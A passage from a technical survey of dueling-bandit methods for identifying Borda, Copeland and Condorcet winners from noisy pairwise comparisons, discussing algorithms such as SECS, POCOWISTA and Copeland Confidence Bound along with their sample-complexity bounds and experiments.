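In P1, the whole difference between the two leaders comes from their duels with option n, while in P2 every opponent contributes a tiny part of it. The two matrices have almost the same Borda gaps, so the reduction takes on the order of n² duels for either one, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Now suppose the learner knows every number in the matrix but not which option is which. For P1, it can first run about 32·ln(n/δ) duels per option against random opponents. This estimates each score to within 1/8, enough to identify the two leaders because all the others trail by more than 1/4. It then duels each leader repeatedly against each remaining option until it finds the one opponent that loses unusually often to one of them. The total number of duels is of order (n/h²)·log(n/δ).

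For P2, even knowing which two options lead would not help much. Their chances of beating any third option differ by only h/(n − 1), and a direct duel between them is almost even, so telling them apart takes on the order of (n/h)² duels. With 1,000 options, h = 1/5 and δ = 0.05, the procedure for P1 takes about 1.5 million duels, while separating the leaders of P2 by direct duels takes about 37 million.

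Could a learner without this knowledge notice the structure of P1 as it went along and get the same saving? Katariya and colleagues use their theorem to show that it could not. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply, because P1 contains the entries 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4 + h, which lie outside the range from 3/8 to 5/8. Their conclusion still holds, since the step of the proof for option 2 works by itself. Raising option 2's chances by slightly more than h/(n − 2) against everyone except option 1 makes it the winner, and for h = 1/5 the raised entries stay well below 1. For large n, option 2 must therefore take part in at least about

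(3/16) · ((n − 2)/h)² · ln(1/(2δ))

duels. With 80 options, h = 1/5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 45,000. The learner can find out quickly that option 1 does better than option 2 against option n. It takes far longer to establish that option 2 doesn't make up for this with small advantages against the other opponents.

### Assuming that a few opponents decide

The learner can stop earlier if it assumes that such small advantages don't add up to much. Katariya and colleagues compare this to an election in which a few top candidates differ on a few points and the many other candidates would lose to any of them.

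To make the assumption precise, they define a partial gap between the Borda winner and option i, using only a set Ω of other opponents:

G_i(Ω) = 2(p_1i − 1/2) + Σ_{j ∈ Ω} (p_1j − p_ij)

If Ω contains all the other options, this equals (n − 1)(s_1 − s_i), so its sign shows which option has the higher Borda score. Let Ω_i be the k opponents for which p_1j and p_ij differ most. Option i satisfies the sparsity assumption if the absolute differences for any k other opponents sum to at most a third of G_i(Ω_i).

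Their algorithm, Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS), is the one described earlier, in which all remaining options duel the same random opponent in each round. After t rounds, it can discard an option in two ways:

- **Score rule.** This is the rule of successive elimination, with a margin of (n/(n − 1))·√(2·ln(4nt²/δ)/t) between two estimated Borda scores.
- **Sparse rule.** After a set number of rounds T_0, compare each pair of remaining options using only their direct duels and the k opponents for which their estimated chances differ most. Discard the option that trails if the partial gap exceeds 6(k + 1)·C_t, where C_t is the margin of error for a single entry of the matrix, roughly √(2n·ln(4n²t²/δ)/t).

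Each opponent appears in only about one round in n, so the margin for one entry is about √n times as wide as the margin for a score. But the difference to be detected is much larger under the sparse rule. In P1, the leaders' scores differ by h/(n − 1), while their partial gap with k = 1 is h. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the score rule needs (n/h)² rounds to separate them and the sparse rule needs n(k + 1)²/h², which reduces the number of rounds by a factor of n/(k + 1)².

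SECS returns the Borda winner with probability at least 1 − 3δ if every inferior option either satisfies the sparsity assumption or has a large enough Borda gap for the score rule to remove it by round T_0. Under these conditions, its bound on the number of comparisons is never worse than the bound for the score rule alone. For P1, the bound is of order (n/h²)·log n, almost as good as if the learner had known the matrix up to relabelling.

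However, the constants in the proof are so large that they favour the sparse rule only when there are more than about 650(k + 1)² options, or 2,600 when k = 1.

The published bound is also too low in some cases. The proof bounds the number of rounds using the partial gap, but the theorem replaces it with the full Borda gap. That replacement is accurate only when the k chosen opponents account for most of the difference, as they do in P1. P2 also satisfies the definition with k = 1, because the direct duel between the leaders counts double in the partial gap. The theorem as stated therefore gives about n log n duels for P2, but Katariya and colleagues show that it needs n².

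If the assumption is false, the sparse rule can discard the Borda winner. Suppose there are 20 options and the two leaders are even with each other. Option 1 beats option 3 with probability 0.75 and each of the other 17 with probability 0.80. Option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.95 and each of the other 17 with probability 0.75. Option 1 has the higher Borda score by about 0.034. But with k = 1 the sparse rule uses only the comparisons with option 3, where option 2 is ahead by 0.2. With δ = 0.1 and the smaller constant that Katariya and colleagues use in their experiments, the sparse rule would discard option 1 after about 35,000 rounds, assuming the estimates stay close to the true values. The score rule would take about 54,000 rounds to discard option 2, so option 1 would be discarded first.

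### The experiments with SECS

Katariya and colleagues compared SECS with the same algorithm without the sparse rule. They set δ = 0.1 and ran each experiment 75 times. They applied the sparse rule from the first round and replaced the constant 6 with 1/2 because they considered the proven value very loose. As they acknowledge, this voids the guarantee.

The synthetic test used P1 with h = 1/5, k = 1 and between 10 and 80 options. The number of duels grew roughly in proportion to n with the sparse rule and to n² without it, as the theory predicts. This is the most favourable case for the sparse rule, because a single opponent accounts for the entire difference between the leaders.

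The other tests used two collections of web-search data, MSLR-WEB10k and MQ2008. *Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback* (Xu, Honda and Sugiyama, 2018), which later used the same collections, describes the first as having 10,000 queries and 136 document features, and the second as having 46 features. Each option is a ranking method that sorts documents by one feature. A duel compares how two methods order two randomly chosen documents. If the orders differ, the method that agrees with the human relevance labels wins, and otherwise a coin flip decides. Katariya and colleagues first estimated the full preference matrix this way, then simulated duels from it.

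With small values of k, SECS found the Borda winner with as few as half the duels, but the advantage disappeared as k grew. The theory allows a far larger, n-fold saving for very small k, but the authors recommend k = 5 for typical problems, where (k + 1)² is 36, not much less than 46.

SECS named the right option in every run, for every reported k. For a single setting, 75 runs without an error exclude an error rate above about 4% with 95% confidence, so the smaller constant seems safe on these matrices. It could still fail on others, as the 20-option example shows. Katariya and colleagues also removed one option from MSLR-WEB10k because its Borda score was very close to the winner's and its differences from the winner didn't follow the sparse pattern. A learner facing a new problem couldn't know which option to remove, and a close rival that breaks the sparsity assumption could make the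 sparse rule fail.

### What other assumptions are worth

Knowing that the options have a consistent order can help too. In the matrix where each option beats every later one with probability 0.6, the learner can keep a current champion and duel it 496 times against each new option. With 1,000 options and δ = 0.05, this takes just under 500,000 duels, while the lower bound for methods without assumptions is about 1.05 million. The champion method can use fewer duels than this bound because it looks for an option that beats all the others, which in other matrices may not be the Borda winner.

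Assuming the Bradley–Terry model helps less, even though it is a stronger assumption. Heckel and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for methods that only have to work when the model holds. The constant is 0.07 if all probabilities lie between 1/4 and 3/4. Assuming the model therefore saves at most a logarithmic factor compared with their method, which doesn't assume it. In this model, two options with nearly equal scores must have nearly equal strengths, so they do about equally well against every opponent, much like the leaders in P2. Heckel and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry matrix can produce any set of Borda scores that some matrix can produce, so assuming the model doesn't rule out the hard cases.

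The exception is when the better option nearly always wins. Finding the best option then becomes a sorting problem, which takes on the order of n log n comparisons. Heckel and colleagues' method would still take on the order of n² log n, because neighbouring options have scores only 1/(n − 1) apart. In their simulations with ten options, methods that exploit the ordering of the options needed fewer comparisons only when the largest win probabilities were close to 1.

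Even when the growth rate can't improve, choosing pairs well can reduce the constant. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a method for finding the k strongest options in Bradley–Terry and similar models. With k = 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, it finds the Borda winner. After each duel, the method re-estimates all the strengths and shifts its comparisons toward pairs that help rule out the most plausible wrong answers. It stops once every set of strengths with a different top k fits the results much worse than the best estimate does. As δ approaches zero, its average number of duels divided by ln(1/δ) approaches the lowest constant that any reliable method can achieve. The result doesn't guarantee the same efficiency at an ordinary setting such as δ = 0.05.

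Richer feedback might also help. Xu and colleagues consider a learner that sees a grade for one option at a time, such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" or "relevant". The learner can calculate the probability that one option gets a higher grade than another from their two grade distributions, so the n distributions determine the whole preference matrix. In their web-search experiments, methods that used the grades directly had lower regret than methods that turned them into duels, but Xu and colleagues could not prove that this holds in general for the Borda winner.

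Choosing opponents well helps much more in finding a Condorcet winner than a Borda winner, because the learner can rule out an option by finding one opponent that usually beats it, while a Borda score depends on every opponent. Saad and colleagues count the duels needed to find a strong opponent for each inferior option separately from those needed to confirm that this opponent wins more than half the time. When there are many options and δ is fixed, their method can need fewer duels than an earlier method based on the same idea, by a factor as large as the number of options.

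## How is a Copeland winner found from noisy comparisons?

A Copeland score depends only on which option in each pair usually wins, so duels against random opponents estimate the wrong quantity. In the four-option matrix, more of these duels only make the learner more confident that option 2, the Borda winner, is ahead of option 1.

Longer matches help, but slowly. If the learner plays a match of 101 duels against each random opponent and records only who won the match, option 1 wins about 58% of its matches and option 2 about 81%. Option 1 overtakes option 2 only when a match has more than about 1,100 duels. Because the learner doesn't know the gaps, no fixed length is sure to be enough. It has to keep duelling each pair it samples until it is clear, at a chosen error probability, which option usually wins.

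### Settling pairs until the winner is certain

The most direct approach is to work on all the pairs at once and stop when the results determine a winner. Urvoy and colleagues did this with SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis of VAriables for Generic Exploration), their general method for several definitions of "best".

In *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013) developed a similar method, preference-based racing, to find the k best options. In each round, it duels every pair that is still open. It puts an interval of half-width √(ln(2n²m/δ)/(2t)) around each pair's share of wins, where t is the number of duels for that pair and m is the maximum allowed. A pair closes when its interval no longer contains 1/2.

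The learner also counts each option's certain wins and losses. An option with z certain losses can beat at most n − 1 − z others, so any option with more certain wins than that is ahead of it. The learner selects an option once enough others are certainly behind it and discards it once enough are certainly ahead. It stops comparing two options when each has been selected or discarded. The method finds the right set with probability at least 1 − δ if no pair needs more than m duels.

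Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested racing by looking for the best three of eight Bundesliga teams, resampling the results of the 20 matches between each pair. Racing needed about a tenth as many comparisons as sampling every pair equally to reach the same accuracy. It saves less when the learner wants a single winner. When choosing k of n options, the rule as printed selects an option only if more than n − k rivals are certainly behind it. This is impossible when k = 1, because each option has only n − 1 rivals, so the method never selects a winner early and has to settle nearly every pair.

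Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, say both methods are inefficient because they naively compare all the pairs. There are 190 pairs among 20 options, but 499,500 among 1,000.

### Treating a settled pair as one observation

Zoghi and colleagues adapt the Borda reduction so that they don't have to determine the winner of every pair. Their method, Scalable Copeland Bandits, contains a solver that obtains one observation of option i as follows.

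1. Draw an opponent j uniformly from the other options.
2. Duel i against j until it is clear which of them usually wins, with an error probability of at most δ/n².
3. Return 1 if i usually wins and 0 otherwise.

The average of these observations approaches the fraction of opponents that i beats, which is its Copeland score divided by n − 1. The learner can therefore pass the observations to an elimination method for multi-armed bandits. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so if the learner stores each verdict, the chance that any verdict is wrong is below δ/2.

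The elimination method uses intervals based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence d. After t observations with average x, the interval for an option contains every q that satisfies

t · d(x, q) ≤ ln(4tn/δ) + 2·ln(ln t)

The learner discards an option when its whole interval lies below another's. These intervals are narrow for options that beat almost everyone. With 100 options, δ = 0.05 and 100 observations, the interval extends 0.27 to each side of an average of 0.5, but only 0.15 below an average of 1. This helps because the learner has to observe the options near the top most often.

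There also can't be many options near the top. Suppose each of g options loses to at most d others. These options form g(g − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one of them a loss. They have at most gd losses in total, so g(g − 1)/2 ≤ gd, and g is at most 2d + 1. For example, at most one option can be unbeaten, and at most three can have one loss or none. If the Copeland winner has few losses, most options have clearly lower scores and drop out after a few observations.

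### What the solver guarantees

The solver can also look for an approximate winner. Write c_i for the fraction of opponents that option i beats and c_w for the highest such fraction. Option i is an ε-approximate Copeland winner if

1 − c_i ≤ (1 + ε)(1 − c_w)

When no pair is exactly even, this means i has at most 1 + ε times as many losses as a Copeland winner. If the winner loses to 10 opponents and ε is 0.2, options with up to 12 losses qualify. If the winner loses to three with the same ε, the limit is 3.6, so only options with three losses qualify. When there is a Condorcet winner, no other option qualifies for any ε.

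Let H_i be the sum of 1/(p_ij − 1/2)² over all opponents j, let H be the largest H_i, and let L be the number of losses of a Copeland winner. Zoghi and colleagues' Lemma 14 gives the cost of finding an ε-approximate winner with probability at least 1 − δ as the order of

H · (log n + min(1/ε², L)) · log(nH/δ)

duels. If all the pairwise gaps are about Δ, then H is about n/Δ². With few losses for the winner, the total grows roughly like n·log n, apart from the last logarithm, while settling every pair costs on the order of n².

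The published proof supports a slightly weaker bound than the formula, with a second logarithmic factor. The proof multiplies the number of observations by the number of duels in each, and both contain a logarithm of 1/δ.

The tolerance saves little unless the winner's number of losses, L, is above 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1. It lets an option qualify with a few extra losses, but it doesn't apply to the pairwise gaps, so the solver still has to determine which option wins each pair it draws, even one with p_ij = 0.501.

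This matters most when two poor options are nearly even. Suppose one option beats all the others with probability 0.7, but options 8 and 9 are only 0.001 from even. That pair adds 1,000,000 to H, even though finding the winner doesn't require knowing which of the two is better. Zoghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may waste comparisons in this way. Saad and colleagues note that when a Condorcet winner exists, this bound is looser than the bound for their method, which looks only for Condorcet winners.

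Random draws can also pick the same pair repeatedly, which adds no information once the learner has determined which option wins. Zoghi and colleagues therefore suggest drawing opponents without replacement when ε is very small. An option's score is then known once it has been compared with every other option, so the learner can also stop when several Copeland winners are exactly tied.

The complete method uses the solver to keep regret low when the number of rounds is unknown. It works in stages, each the square of the previous one in length: 4 duels, then 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. In a stage of T duels, it runs the solver with a failure probability of log(T)/T. If the solver finishes early, the learner duels the option it returned against itself until the stage ends. If the solver runs out of duels, the next stage starts from scratch.

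### Optimism about the candidate, pessimism about its challenger

In the same paper, Zoghi and colleagues propose a second method, Copeland Confidence Bound, which can leave irrelevant pairs undecided. It puts a confidence interval around the share of duels i has won against j. The interval's half-width is √(α·ln(t)/t_ij), where t is the total number of duels so far, t_ij is the number between i and j, and α is a constant above 1/2.

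The learner first chooses a candidate optimistically. For each option, it counts the opponents that the option might still beat, meaning that the upper end of the confidence interval for its chance of winning is at least 1/2. It picks an option with the highest count. It then chooses a challenger pessimistically. Among the opponents whose results against the candidate are still unclear, it usually picks the one with the highest upper estimate of its chance of beating the candidate. A win for the candidate strengthens the evidence that it is a Copeland winner, and a loss helps to rule it out.

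The learner can rule out an option by finding L + 1 opponents that beat it, since a Copeland winner loses to only L. It keeps a shortlist of such opponents for each inferior option and returns to them when that option looks promising again. An option can look promising again because the intervals widen as t grows, which can make a clear pair unclear. When there are few Copeland winners and each has few losses, the regret over T rounds is of order n² + n·log T, with constants that depend on the gaps.

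The n² term doesn't grow with time, but it can dominate in any realistic experiment. With 200 ranking methods, a number Zoghi and colleagues consider realistic for the search engine Bing, ln T reaches 200 only after e^200 duels, far more than anyone could run. Their simulations fit the theory. Copeland Confidence Bound had the lowest regret in a search problem with five options, while Scalable Copeland Bandits did much better in an artificial problem with 500 options. The five-option problem has no Condorcet winner, and a method that assumes one had steadily growing regret on it.

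Komiyama and colleagues later reduced the regret further. In simulations based on web-search data, their method had less than a third of its competitors' regret. But methods designed for low regret never have to stop and name a winner. A method that must name one also needs a way to determine when it has enough evidence.

### How much evidence proves a Copeland winner?

According to Komiyama and colleagues, such evidence must set an upper limit on the proposed winner's number of losses and a lower limit on every other option's, and the upper limit must not exceed any of the lower limits.

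They illustrate this with a matrix in which option 1 beats each of three others with probability 0.6, while those three form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. A learner that knows there is a Condorcet winner can find it by determining which option wins in each of the three pairs in the cycle. Each of those options loses to another, so option 1 must be the winner. This takes about 45 duels if the learner allows an error probability of 0.05/6 per pair and uses the known gaps to set the number of duels.

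These results don't prove that option 1 is a Copeland winner, because it could still lose to every other option. The learner has to establish at least two wins for option 1, and each takes about 240 duels. It has enough evidence after about 495 duels if it settles option 1's pairs with options 2 and 3 and the pair that gives option 4 a loss. Option 1 then has two certain wins, and every other option has at least one certain loss, so none can have more than two wins.

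### POCOWISTA

*Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) uses this kind of evidence in a simple method called POCOWISTA, for "potential Copeland winner stays algorithm". The method also handles ties, but the version without them is easier to follow.

The learner keeps two scores for each option. The current score is the number of opponents it is known to beat. The potential score adds all the opponents with which its pair is still open, as if it would beat every one of them. The learner then repeats these steps:

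1. Take the option with the highest potential score.
2. Among the options it has not yet met, take the one with the highest current score as its opponent.
3. Settle the pair and update both scores of both options.
4. Stop if some option's current score is at least as high as every other option's potential score, and name that option.

This choice of opponent makes the verdict useful whichever option wins. If the first option wins, its current score rises and a strong rival's potential falls. If it loses, the learner finds out early that this leading candidate may not be the winner.

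Suppose there are four options and a single duel always reveals the better option. Option 1 beats options 2 and 3, option 2 beats options 3 and 4, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 1. Options 1 and 2 are both Copeland winners, with two wins each. At the start, every current score is 0 and every potential score is 3. The learner breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered option.

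| Round | Pair | Winner | Current scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Potential scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 4 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 4 and 2 | 2 | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

After round 3, option 4 could still finish with three wins, so the learner tests it next. When option 4 loses to option 2, no option can finish with more than two wins. Option 1 already has two, so the learner stops and returns it as a Copeland winner. The learner has settled four of the six pairs and has not established that option 2 is also a Copeland winner, but it only needs to find one.

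### Deciding when a pair is settled

With noisy duels, step 3 becomes a series of duels with a check after each one. POCOWISTA uses a test that starts by treating all values of p_ij between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and updates their plausibility with Bayes' rule. It settles the pair when the plausibility of an even match has fallen far enough below its starting level. After t duels, of which option i won w, this happens when

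(t + 1) · C(t, w) / 2^t ≤ δ′

Here C(t, w) is the number of ways to choose w duels out of t, and δ′ is the error probability allowed for the pair. The learner declares the option with more wins the winner of the pair. With ordinary duels, 20 options and δ = 0.05, the learner sets δ′ to 0.05/190, and an option that wins every duel needs 16 wins to be declared the winner.

Checking after every duel doesn't increase the risk of error here. The starting plausibility of the true value of p_ij, divided by its current plausibility, is 1 on average at every stage, so the probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ′ is at most δ′. A verdict is wrong only if the true value is on the opposite side of 1/2 from the one the results favor. The results make such a value even less plausible than 1/2, so its ratio must have reached 1/δ′ too. The error probability is therefore at most δ′ per pair and at most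 δ over all pairs.

The full method finds a Copeland winner with probability at least 1 − δ. If every gap is at least Δ, it needs at most on the order of (n²·log n/Δ²)·log(1/δ) duels, and Bengs and colleagues prove that the n² growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Their upper bound has large constants. With 20 options and δ = 0.05, it allows about 22,600 duels for a single pair with a gap of 0.1.

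POCOWISTA chooses pairs by the options' scores and ignores how close each pair is to even. In the earlier four-option matrix, it would begin with option 1's three nearly even pairs if it broke ties in favour of the lower-numbered option. A learner that settled the three easy pairs first could leave one of option 1's pairs undecided and save about a third of the 72,000 duels needed to settle all six.

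### The test on 20 options

Bengs and colleagues compared POCOWISTA with SAVAGE and preference-based racing on random preference matrices with 20 options. They also tested a variant that assumes preferences are transitive, so that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k. When i beats j, the variant also credits i with wins over every option j is known to beat, and j with losses to every option known to beat i. If the assumption holds, the variant settles at most n pairs, and its bound grows like n·log n instead of n²·log n. However, the assumption rules out cycles, and so excludes the cases the Copeland rule was introduced to handle.

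The table gives the average number of duels over 100 runs with δ = 0.05.

| | Gaps of at least 0.1 | Gaps of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| POCOWISTA | 3,621 | 69,218 |
| Transitive variant | 1,854 | 9,346 |
| SAVAGE | 26,641 | 189,721 |

Racing took 34,449 duels in the easier class. The bounds for a single pair account for only part of POCOWISTA's advantage over SAVAGE. They contain the factor ln(n/(√δ·Δ)) for POCOWISTA and ln(n²/(δ·Δ)) for SAVAGE. For a gap Δ of 0.1, these factors are 6.8 and 11.3, a ratio of 1.7, while the observed ratio is more than 7. The rest must come from pairs that POCOWISTA leaves undecided and from constants that these expressions omit.

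None of the methods named a wrong option in any run. With δ = 0.05, a method may be wrong in 5% of runs, but at that rate 100 runs without an error would have only a 0.6% chance of happening. The real error rates were therefore very likely well below 5%, so the methods ran more duels than they needed to.

Bengs and colleagues attribute this to the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among all the pairs. POCOWISTA allows each of the 190 pairs an error probability of only 0.026%. This is stricter than necessary, because it may never settle some pairs and a wrong result between two poor options usually doesn't change the winner. A less cautious rule would save only a modest number of duels, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the error probability. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced POCOWISTA's average from 4,208 duels to 3,368.

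Caution about single pairs can't explain the variant's perfect record, though. Bengs and colleagues note that the random matrices need not be transitive. If each pair's direction had been an independent coin flip, the matrices would have contained many cycles. With gaps spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, 1,854 duels can settle only about 20 of the 190 pairs. Each of the other 170 could have favored either option, so the variant would often have named the wrong winner.

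POCOWISTA's total in the easier class is also surprisingly low for such matrices. The highest Copeland score among 20 options would usually be about 14, so the learner would have to establish at least five losses for each of the 19 rivals, which means settling 95 pairs with roughly 10,000 duels. The reported total of 3,621 duels is almost the same as the 3,581 POCOWISTA needed when Bengs and colleagues used only matrices with a Condorcet winner. The test matrices were probably closer to a consistent order than independent coin flips would make them, so the sevenfold advantage over SAVAGE may not hold for preferences with many cycles. The advantage was 2.7-fold in the class with smaller gaps.

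For the matrices with a Condorcet winner, Bengs and colleagues also ran SELECT, a method for finding only such winners. It needed 2,721 duels, fewer than POCOWISTA, but they had given it the smallest gap in the matrix, which isn't available in practice.

### Later work

*The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) applies a stopping rule much like POCOWISTA's to a fixed group of voters, each with a ranking that the learner can uncover in part. One option is certain to beat another once the learner has found that more than half of the voters prefer it. The learner can declare an option a Copeland winner when its lowest possible score is at least as high as every rival's highest possible score. Given all the rankings, an optimization program can compute the smallest set of answers that would have been enough. The answers contain no noise, so the learner never has to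 repeat a question, and the method doesn't reduce the number of duels needed to settle a close pair.

In 2026, Saad and colleagues still cited the 2015 solver by Zoghi and colleagues as the work on finding Copeland winners from noisy duels with a fixed error probability. Saad and colleagues' new method doesn't replace that solver, because it assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Without one, an option known to lose to another can still be the Copeland winner.

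## When does finding a Copeland winner require comparing almost every pair?

Whether a learner must compare almost every pair depends mainly on L, the number of opponents that beat the Copeland winner. If L is small, the learner can leave most pairs undecided. If the winner beats only about half of its opponents, the learner has to determine which option wins in nearly every pair, even if there is no noise and one duel decides a pair for certain.

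### One duel per pair

Without noise, a Condorcet winner is cheap to find. The learner runs a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 duels because each duel removes one option. Every removed option has lost once, so only the survivor can be the Condorcet winner. In a balanced draw the survivor has already beaten at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ opponents, and the learner tests it against the others. The total is at most

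2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2

With 101 options, 194 of the 5,050 possible duels are enough to find the Condorcet winner, if there is one. Three computer scientists proved in 1997 that no method can do better in the worst case, and Procaccia rediscovered the result in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem* (2008).

If the survivor fails the test, there is no Condorcet winner, and finding a Copeland winner can take far more duels. Suppose n is odd and the options stand in a circle, each beating the next (n − 1)/2 clockwise, so that all have the same Copeland score. Suppose also that the learner stops without comparing u and v, where u beats v. Reversing that result would make v the only Copeland winner without changing any duel the learner has seen, so its answer would be wrong unless it had named v. The learner can therefore skip only the (n − 1)/2 pairs that its chosen option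 loses. It has to compare the other (n − 1)²/2 pairs, or 5,000 of the 5,050 when there are 101 options.

In *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, Dey (2016) uses the same circle to show that a learner must compare every pair to list all the Copeland winners, because reversing any result changes the list. Goyal, Jayapaul and Raman proved that naming just one winner also takes on the order of n² duels. Arora and Kumar (2026) state in *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* that this holds for randomized methods too.

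Allowing a small error probability δ saves few comparisons on the circle. Suppose the result of one pair, chosen at random, is reversed. A learner that skipped that pair gives the same answer as before, which is right only if it named the option that gained a win, and the chance of this is at most 1/n. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the learner must therefore compare at least a fraction 1 − δ − 1/n of the pairs on average. For n = 101 options and δ = 0.05, that is 94% of the pairs.

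Arora and Kumar attribute the difficulty to having to count wins, since a single win can decide the result. To rule out a candidate for Condorcet winner, the learner only has to find one loss. The difference persists on a quantum computer, which can query many pairs in superposition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of √n queries to find a Condorcet winner and n^1.5 to find one Copeland winner.

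### How the winner's losses set the cost

The circle is an extreme case because its winners lose to half of the other options. In general, a learner that must never be wrong has to find at least L losses for every option it does not name. If it found fewer for some option x, x might win all its remaining pairs and finish with fewer than L losses, while the named option has at least L. Each pair produces one loss, so the learner must compare at least (n − 1)L pairs. For the circle, this again gives (n − 1)²/2.

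*An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs* (2021) gives a method that finds every Copeland winner with on the order of Ln duels when L is at least 1, without needing L in advance. The method sets a trial limit α on losses and repeatedly pairs options that have not yet met, removing an option at its α-th loss. When few options remain, it compares each of them with every other option, including those removed. If the best one has fewer than α losses, it is a Copeland winner, since every removed option has at least α. Otherwise, the method repeats the process with a larger α.

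The number of duels stays low because at most 2d + 1 options can have d or fewer losses, by the counting argument from the Copeland solver. The removal stage can therefore continue until at most 2α − 1 options remain. This stage uses at most αn duels, and comparing the remaining options with every other option takes at most another 2αn. If α doubles after each failure, the total is still of order Ln. The limit of 2d + 1 cannot be lowered, because a circle of 2d + 1 options can beat all the options outside it.

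### The lower bound with noise

Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound for noisy duels. Suppose that no pair is exactly even and that w is the only Copeland winner. Let ℓ_j be the number of opponents that beat option j, and let m_j = ℓ_j − L be the number of points by which j trails w. Any method that finds a Copeland winner with probability at least 1 − δ, for every matrix without even pairs, needs on average at least

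ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ_{j ≠ w} C_j · min_z 1/d(p_jz, 1 − p_jz)

duels. The minimum is over the options z that beat j, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Borda lower bound. For a pair with a small gap Δ, d(p_jz, 1 − p_jz) is about 8Δ², so the last factor is about 1/(8Δ²) for j's clearest loss.

Bengs and colleagues define C_j as the larger of two expressions. Writing it in terms of L makes it simpler:

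C_j = (L + m_j)/(m_j + 1) if L ≥ 1

C_j = 1/2 if L = 0

When L = 0 and j's only loss is to w, their proof gives 1 instead of 1/2.

The factor C_j measures how many separate ways j could overtake the winner. Option j has L + m_j losses and would lead if any m_j + 1 of them were really wins. The learner has to rule this out for every group of m_j + 1 losses. The losses divide into about (L + m_j)/(m_j + 1) non-overlapping groups, and each group needs its own evidence of about ln(1/(2.4δ)). For example, if the winner has 49 losses and j is one point behind, j has 50 losses and would lead if any two of them were really wins, so C_j is 25. If the winner is unbeaten, j could overtake it only if all of j's losses were really wins, so there is just one group, however many losses j has.

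The worst case combines a winner that beats only slightly more than half the field with rivals close behind. If all the gaps equal Δ and the winner leads by a few points, the bound is of order

(n²/Δ²) · log(1/δ)

Bengs and colleagues construct such matrices and show that a lead of about f points divides this bound by f.

Reversing one result in the circle of 101 options creates a single winner with 49 losses. Of the other options, 99 are one point behind the winner and one is two points behind. If every pairwise gap is 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 65,000 duels, compared with about 1,300 if the options have a consistent order with the same gaps. Settling every pair with the rule for a single known gap is a simple method, but it takes about 2.9 million duels. That is about 45 times the circle's bound, although both grow roughly like n².

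For moderate values of L, the lower bound grows too slowly. Suppose the same kind of circle contains only the top 11 options, all of which beat the other 90, and those 90 have a consistent order. Then L is 4, and the C_j add up to about 122. Without noise, an error-free learner would still have to compare at least 400 pairs. When L is about √n, the sum of the C_j is at most of order n, while the number of comparisons needed without noise is of order n^1.5. Noise can't make the problem easier, because a learner that could see the true direction of each pair could simulate noisy duels itself.

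Bengs and colleagues mention that a lower bound would be easier to interpret if it summed over all the losses of every option. Such a bound can't hold in general, because it would be of order n² even when there is a Condorcet winner.

### Why some Copeland bounds are nearly linear

For an exact winner and gaps of at least Δ, the bound for the solver by Zoghi and colleagues is of order

n(L + log n)/Δ²

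times logarithmic factors. This seems to contradict a lower bound of order n²/Δ² until one looks at L. In the worst case L is about n/2, and then both bounds grow like n².

Both terms in the bound follow from the counting argument. If the options are ranked from fewest losses to most, the k-th has at least (k − 1)/2 losses, so a learner that draws random opponents for it needs at most about 2n/(k − 1) of them on average to find a loss. Adding this up over all the options gives about 2n·ln n, which is enough when L = 0, because one loss then rules an option out.

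When the winner has L > 0 losses, the learner must estimate how many losses each option has. Options with more than 2L losses are easy to distinguish from the winner. The others may need to be compared with almost every other option, but there are at most 4L + 1 of them, so this adds on the order of nL pairs. Each pair takes about 1/Δ² duels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Whether L is small depends on where the preferences come from. Zoghi and colleagues find that L is usually small in web-search data. But if a coin flip decided which option wins each pair among 1,000 options, the Copeland winner would lose to about 450 of them. Bengs and colleagues call existing methods nearly optimal because they match the worst-case bound up to logarithmic factors. But a method whose bound grows like n² is far from optimal when there are many options and a dominant winner. Komiyama and colleagues similarly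 find that, for regret, the dependence on L is necessary for some preference matrices but not for typical ones.

### What knowing that a Condorcet winner exists saves

Without noise, the learner would skip only the test at the end of the knockout tournament, saving about half of the duels. With noise, the savings can be much larger, because the learner may not have to determine which option is better in close pairs that include the winner. If every other option clearly loses to another option, the remaining one must be the winner.

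Saad and colleagues describe two earlier approaches. A method by Maiti and colleagues from 2024 looks for the only row of the preference matrix in which every entry is above 1/2. With high probability, it needs on the order of

log(1/δ) · Σ_{i ≠ w} 1/(p_wi − 1/2)²

duels, ignoring other logarithms. Every term comes from a duel with the winner w, so close pairs in the winner's row are expensive even if other duels would quickly rule out the same options.

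Zohar Karnin's method from 2016 first explores the matrix to find a likely winner and a strong opponent for every other option, and then verifies the result. Let γ_i(1) be the gap in option i's clearest loss, γ_i(2) the gap in its next clearest, and so on. The part of Karnin's average cost that grows with log(1/δ) is of order

log(1/δ) · Σ_{i ≠ w} 1/γ_i(1)²
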